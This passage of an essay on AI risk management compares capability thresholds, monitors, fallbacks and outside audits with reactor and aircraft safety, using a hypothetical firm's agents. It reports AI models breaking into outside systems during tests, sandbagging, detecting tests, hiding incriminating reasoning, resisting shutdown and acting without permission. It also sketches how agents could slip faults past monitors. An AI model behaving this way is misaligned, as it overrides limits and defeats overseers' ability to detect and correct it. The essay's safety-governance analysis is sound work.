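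The paper already includes much of Calder's scheme. The main changes since then are how fast incidents unfold and where they begin. In one of the paper's scenarios, journalists discover that political operatives are using a model to destabilise a small country. The company's security manager calls an emergency meeting, and the company brings back a limit on prompts per hour, which it lifts several months later. That response suits harm that develops over weeks through customers' use of a model. If a company were losing $1 million a minute, an hour spent gathering people for the meeting would cost $60 million. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were in an internal test, so there were no customers to block.

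In their 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues covered gentler measures and fallbacks in detail but left the division of authority to others, apart from some questions for developers to consider. Later proposals on who may halt a run and who must approve a long pause partly fill that gap, but they cover gentler measures and fallbacks in less detail.

The paper's main caveat still applies. Its corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model. If Calder ran its forty agents on a model that anyone can download, it could still stop them, but a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw in that model could not stop the agents other people run on it.

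## Where does the comparison with reactors and aircraft fail?

Calder's trip points, allowed times and logs come from industries with decades of operating records and regulators who can refuse a request for an exception. AI companies have short operating records and mostly judge their own exceptions. A company can account for some of these differences in how it builds its scheme, but others will leave the scheme weaker than a reactor's however carefully the company builds it.

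### Tests in place of physics

A reactor's pressure limit is based on calculations about water and steel that engineers can check in a laboratory. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a capability threshold, such as the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's policy. Developers decide whether a model has reached the threshold by testing the model and judging what the results mean.

Some AI thresholds are still undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that lists possibly dangerous capabilities whose exact thresholds and safeguards "are not clear at present". In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares such commitments to a rough first version of a product, released to find its faults. He warns against mistaking them for the risk management of a mature industry, which AI researchers could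 take decades to match.

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show which was stronger. A saturated test can't show whether a model has crossed a higher limit, just as a pressure gauge that stops at 90 bar can't trigger a trip at 95.

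Forecasts did little better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The METR and staff estimates are compatible, because someone can write code 12 times faster without the company's models improving 12 times faster. But a threshold for "acceleration" would give very different results depending on which estimate it used. Days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold, based on what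 it expected from future models.

Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report says that the company's models sometimes did this, and that a model could deliberately underperform. This could make it hard to set a shutdown limit from test results, as it would be for a pressure vessel whose pressure fell whenever a technician attached a gauge.

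Even an honest test score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), though he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most assessments study one model alone, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in a November paper, because a model may answer safely at first and give harmful information later in the conversation.

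Outside testers are also short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' skill in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra instead of the agreed five, NPR reports. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A company could try to allow for all this the way engineers do for the vessel. Suppose it wants stronger safeguards ready before a model can complete 50% of a set of hard hacking tasks. Its tests may score a model 15 points too low, scores rise by up to 5 points a week, and the safeguards take three weeks to install. It should then start installing them when a model scores 20% (50 − 15 − 15). With a margin that wide, the company would often pay for safeguards that a model never needed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, calls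 for better measurement partly to reduce the need for large margins. The problem is worse if a model can hide its skill, because then nobody knows whether 15 points is the largest possible error.

The best reply is that many useful limits don't depend on such a test. Calder's agents aren't allowed to change the table of bank details, and they must stop for review after 60 minutes. Calder can set both limits without knowing how clever the model is. It does need to know that the gateway will enforce them, which is less certain with a model that is better at hacking, but Calder can test the gateway by attacking it.

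A company cannot use access limits to decide whether to train or release a more capable model, though. That decision still depends on capability tests, and here the AI scheme is weaker than a reactor's.

### Too few accidents to count

The formula for a reactor's allowed time requires the accident frequency both with the equipment working and with it broken. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control over AI is zero, and that there is no established way to break the path to such an event into steps with their own probabilities. OpenAI therefore could not have calculated its 30 minutes that way.

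A short record with no disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a company completes 1,000 training runs without a disaster, the chance of disaster on each run could still be as high as about 1 in 330, at the usual 95% confidence.

Near misses are more common. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 AI tests in July 2026 and found three in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. The first three give a rate of about 1 in 47,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. Most of those tests may also have had no connection to the outside world, so models with such a connection might break in far more often.

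The cases dated back to April, and two of the three organisations had not known about the intrusions. A company that counts only the incidents people notice would have missed those two.

Staff can use near misses to estimate how often each protection fails, which they can't learn from a count of catastrophes. Suppose Calder's agents try to exceed their access 200 times a year, the gateway wrongly lets through 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those. Calder should then expect about one unnoticed intrusion every five years. Measuring that rate directly would take decades, but staff can measure the gateway's and the monitor's failure rates in a few weeks by testing them with harmless attempts.

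Those figures are even enough to calculate an allowed time. With the monitor off, unnoticed intrusions rise from 0.2 to 2 a year, an increase of 1.8. If Calder accepts an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per outage, the monitor may be off for 0.001 ÷ 1.8 of a year, or just under five hours.

This arithmetic assumes that the gateway and monitor fail independently. In OpenAI's September run, the network restriction and the automatic stop both failed. If those failures shared a cause, multiplying the two rates would have underestimated the chance of both happening. The failure rates also go out of date. A pump's failure rate changes slowly, but Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and each may behave differently from the last. Calder would have to repeat its tests with every new model and treat the old rates as a rough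 guide.

Reports of a company's near misses would be more useful if others could see them. As of September, no US federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), and California was considering adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in to its definition of a critical incident. There may be many such incidents. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

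The nuclear industry's early allowed times also rested largely on engineers' judgement. The shortage of AI accidents therefore mainly affects the order of work, which means an AI company should start with short times and strict limits, then loosen them as test results accumulate.

### Fast systems that may notice the limits

Calder's forty agents can make 2,400 changes in the 30 minutes a person might take to check an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues list the mismatch between a 30-minute monitoring delay and agents' speed among the gaps in what AI companies have published.

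Reactors can also change too fast for people to respond. Chernobyl's power surge took about four seconds, and engineers handle such speeds with automatic trips. Gruetzemacher compares automatic circuit breakers for AI with reactor trips and stock-market halts, and thinks companies and governments could install them now with relatively little political difficulty. When events move this fast, the machine stops first and a person decides afterwards whether it may continue.

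A harder problem is that an AI model may behave differently when it detects a monitor, while steam pressure is the same whether or not anybody records it. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models understand their monitoring better than researchers believe. On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute said in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to News Anyway, OpenAI's report on Astra describes it as less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Gruetzemacher cites a 2025 finding that some models resisted shutdown in tests. In 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more likely to continue without asking permission, a related but milder fault.

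Calder's gateway and its separate copy of the log help here because they work whatever an agent intends. Banks and nuclear guards have long defended against people who study the rules to evade them, so security is a better model than pressure vessels.

This protects Calder much better against forbidden actions than against harmful use of permitted ones. An agent that is allowed to edit software could hide a fault in an ordinary change, and nothing in the log would look odd. Counts of refused requests also become harder to trust. If they fall from 20 a month to 2, the agents may have improved, or they may have learned which requests raise an alarm. A reactor owner has to check whether staff are bypassing a trip, but doesn't have to worry that the reactor itself is trying to. This difference weakens the scheme, and it will matter more if monitoring keeps getting harder.

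### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI system that checks prescriptions in a hospital or balances supply and demand on a power grid could injure people. Aviation is a better guide than reactors in such cases, because an airliner carries enough fuel to reach another airport, and the crew choose that airport before take-off.

Calder can fall back on last year's software for fraud screening, much as a plane can divert to another airport. It could require a working fallback as a condition of operating, like the rule that both relief valves must work. If the old software failed its monthly test, Calder would have, say, 72 hours to repair it before having to move some of the work back to people until the software passed.

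The fallback must also be independent of the system it replaces. If the fallback is an older model from the same developer, running in the same data centre, an order that stops the developer or shuts the building disables both. It also needs enough capacity for all the customers who will switch to it at once. A grid operator may have a contract with a second supplier, but so may a hundred other customers of the first.

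People who depend on an AI system can lose the ability to stop it without ever deciding to give that up. Gruetzemacher counts it as a form of accidental loss of control if people rely on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch it off. Calder's threshold for pausing its agents, a 1 in 300 chance that an attack is real, could rise in this way. Suppose the $100,000 cost of a pause doubles each year, as experienced staff leave and more systems come to rely on the agents, while a real attack would still cost $30 million. After five years the threshold would be about 1 in 9. After nine years a pause would cost $51 million, and on these figures Calder would leave the agents running even if it knew the attack was real.

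The remedy is to limit how much a pause disrupts work. Calder could switch to its fallback on an ordinary day each quarter, record the disruption, and treat an increase as a warning, as it would an increase in open exceptions. The quarterly switch would also give staff practice in working without the agents.

Gruetzemacher argues for the same kind of preparation on a national scale, starting with food supplies, medicine supplies and backup power. Leaders who know that a shutdown will do only manageable harm are more likely to order one. His argument is conceptual, and there is little evidence on how hospitals or grids would cope without an AI service. Within those limits, the reasoning is sound, and it implies that organisations that prepare early can design their operations to limit the harm from a shutdown. An organisation that waits until it can no longer work without the system loses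 most of the benefit of being able to shut it down.

### Copies that a stop order doesn't reach

If regulators find a fault in a type of aircraft, they can ground all of them, because they know who owns each one. A model's weights are a computer file, and once the public or a thief has a copy, preventing its use becomes very hard (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*).

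Researchers examined what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work, and rated how ready each technical measure was. "High" means no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track AI chips through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
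| Restrict the public release of risky models | High |
| Secure model weights against theft | Medium |
| Chips that can verify their own location | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

Most of the measures rated high for readiness need political agreement more than engineering. Those rated low include the hardware lock that would help most after a theft, because it would stop the stolen file from running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues found that most of the plans they studied rely on measures with low readiness, and they warn that governments must build these measures before needing them.

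In the incidents that prompted this year's rules at OpenAI, one company ran the models on its own systems, so a stop order could reach them. A stop order can also reach any other model that its developer has neither released nor lost, but once someone else has a copy, only they can stop that copy.

Releasing a model's weights is more like crossing a safety limit than like running with a broken pump, because the company cannot undo it. Allowing a set time to fix the problem therefore makes no sense, and the company has to make the whole decision beforehand. Even then, a scheme of limits and overrides covers only those who choose to follow it or whose government forces them to, and no change in its design removes that weakness.

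### Who reviews the company?

When PSEG wanted 28 more hours at Hope Creek, NRC staff did their own risk calculation before agreeing. An AI company often sets the limit, grants the exception and reviews the result itself, and it may not be clear who inside the company does these things. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in public documents as having the authority to pause or restrict a model, or as responsible for incident reporting or assessing catastrophic risk, though they note that the companies may have named people internally.

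Outside review has grown quickly, though from almost nothing. In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees', though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Later that month the leaders of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

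OpenAI announced four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms of all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Restrictions |
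|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and may withhold some information |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
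| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which the announcement doesn't define |

The publication terms are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

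Employees may be wary of talking to outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, a supervisor with a doubt like the one at Hope Creek would probably hesitate to take it to an assessor.

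Reviewers with good access find things that the company's own report plays down. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's public August risk report understated how much its research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help rivals go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is fair, and it also supports having a regulator that can read the unredacted version.

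Reviewers are also few and short of time. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. By one estimate quoted by NPR, only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, and most people with the skills have worked with the companies or know people there.

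Money can also bias a review. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the example of Germany's boiler inspectors. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an inspection association, which became the first TÜV, now a familiar name in vehicle and product testing. Industry can therefore start a credible inspection system itself.

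Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 bar AI auditors from having a financial interest that would impair their judgement, reviewing their own earlier work, or assigning to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The laws do not require any AI company to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

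The recommendations that Newsom released in November would go much further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies so that no company could choose its own. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News.

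That would be close to what the NRC does, and nothing about AI makes it impossible. Self-review weakens every company's scheme today, including Calder's, but legislators could fix much of that. OpenAI's outside assessors can publish a critical report, whereas the NRC can keep a reactor shut until it is satisfied. A company that wants its restart decisions to carry similar weight could give an assessor that veto without waiting for a law.
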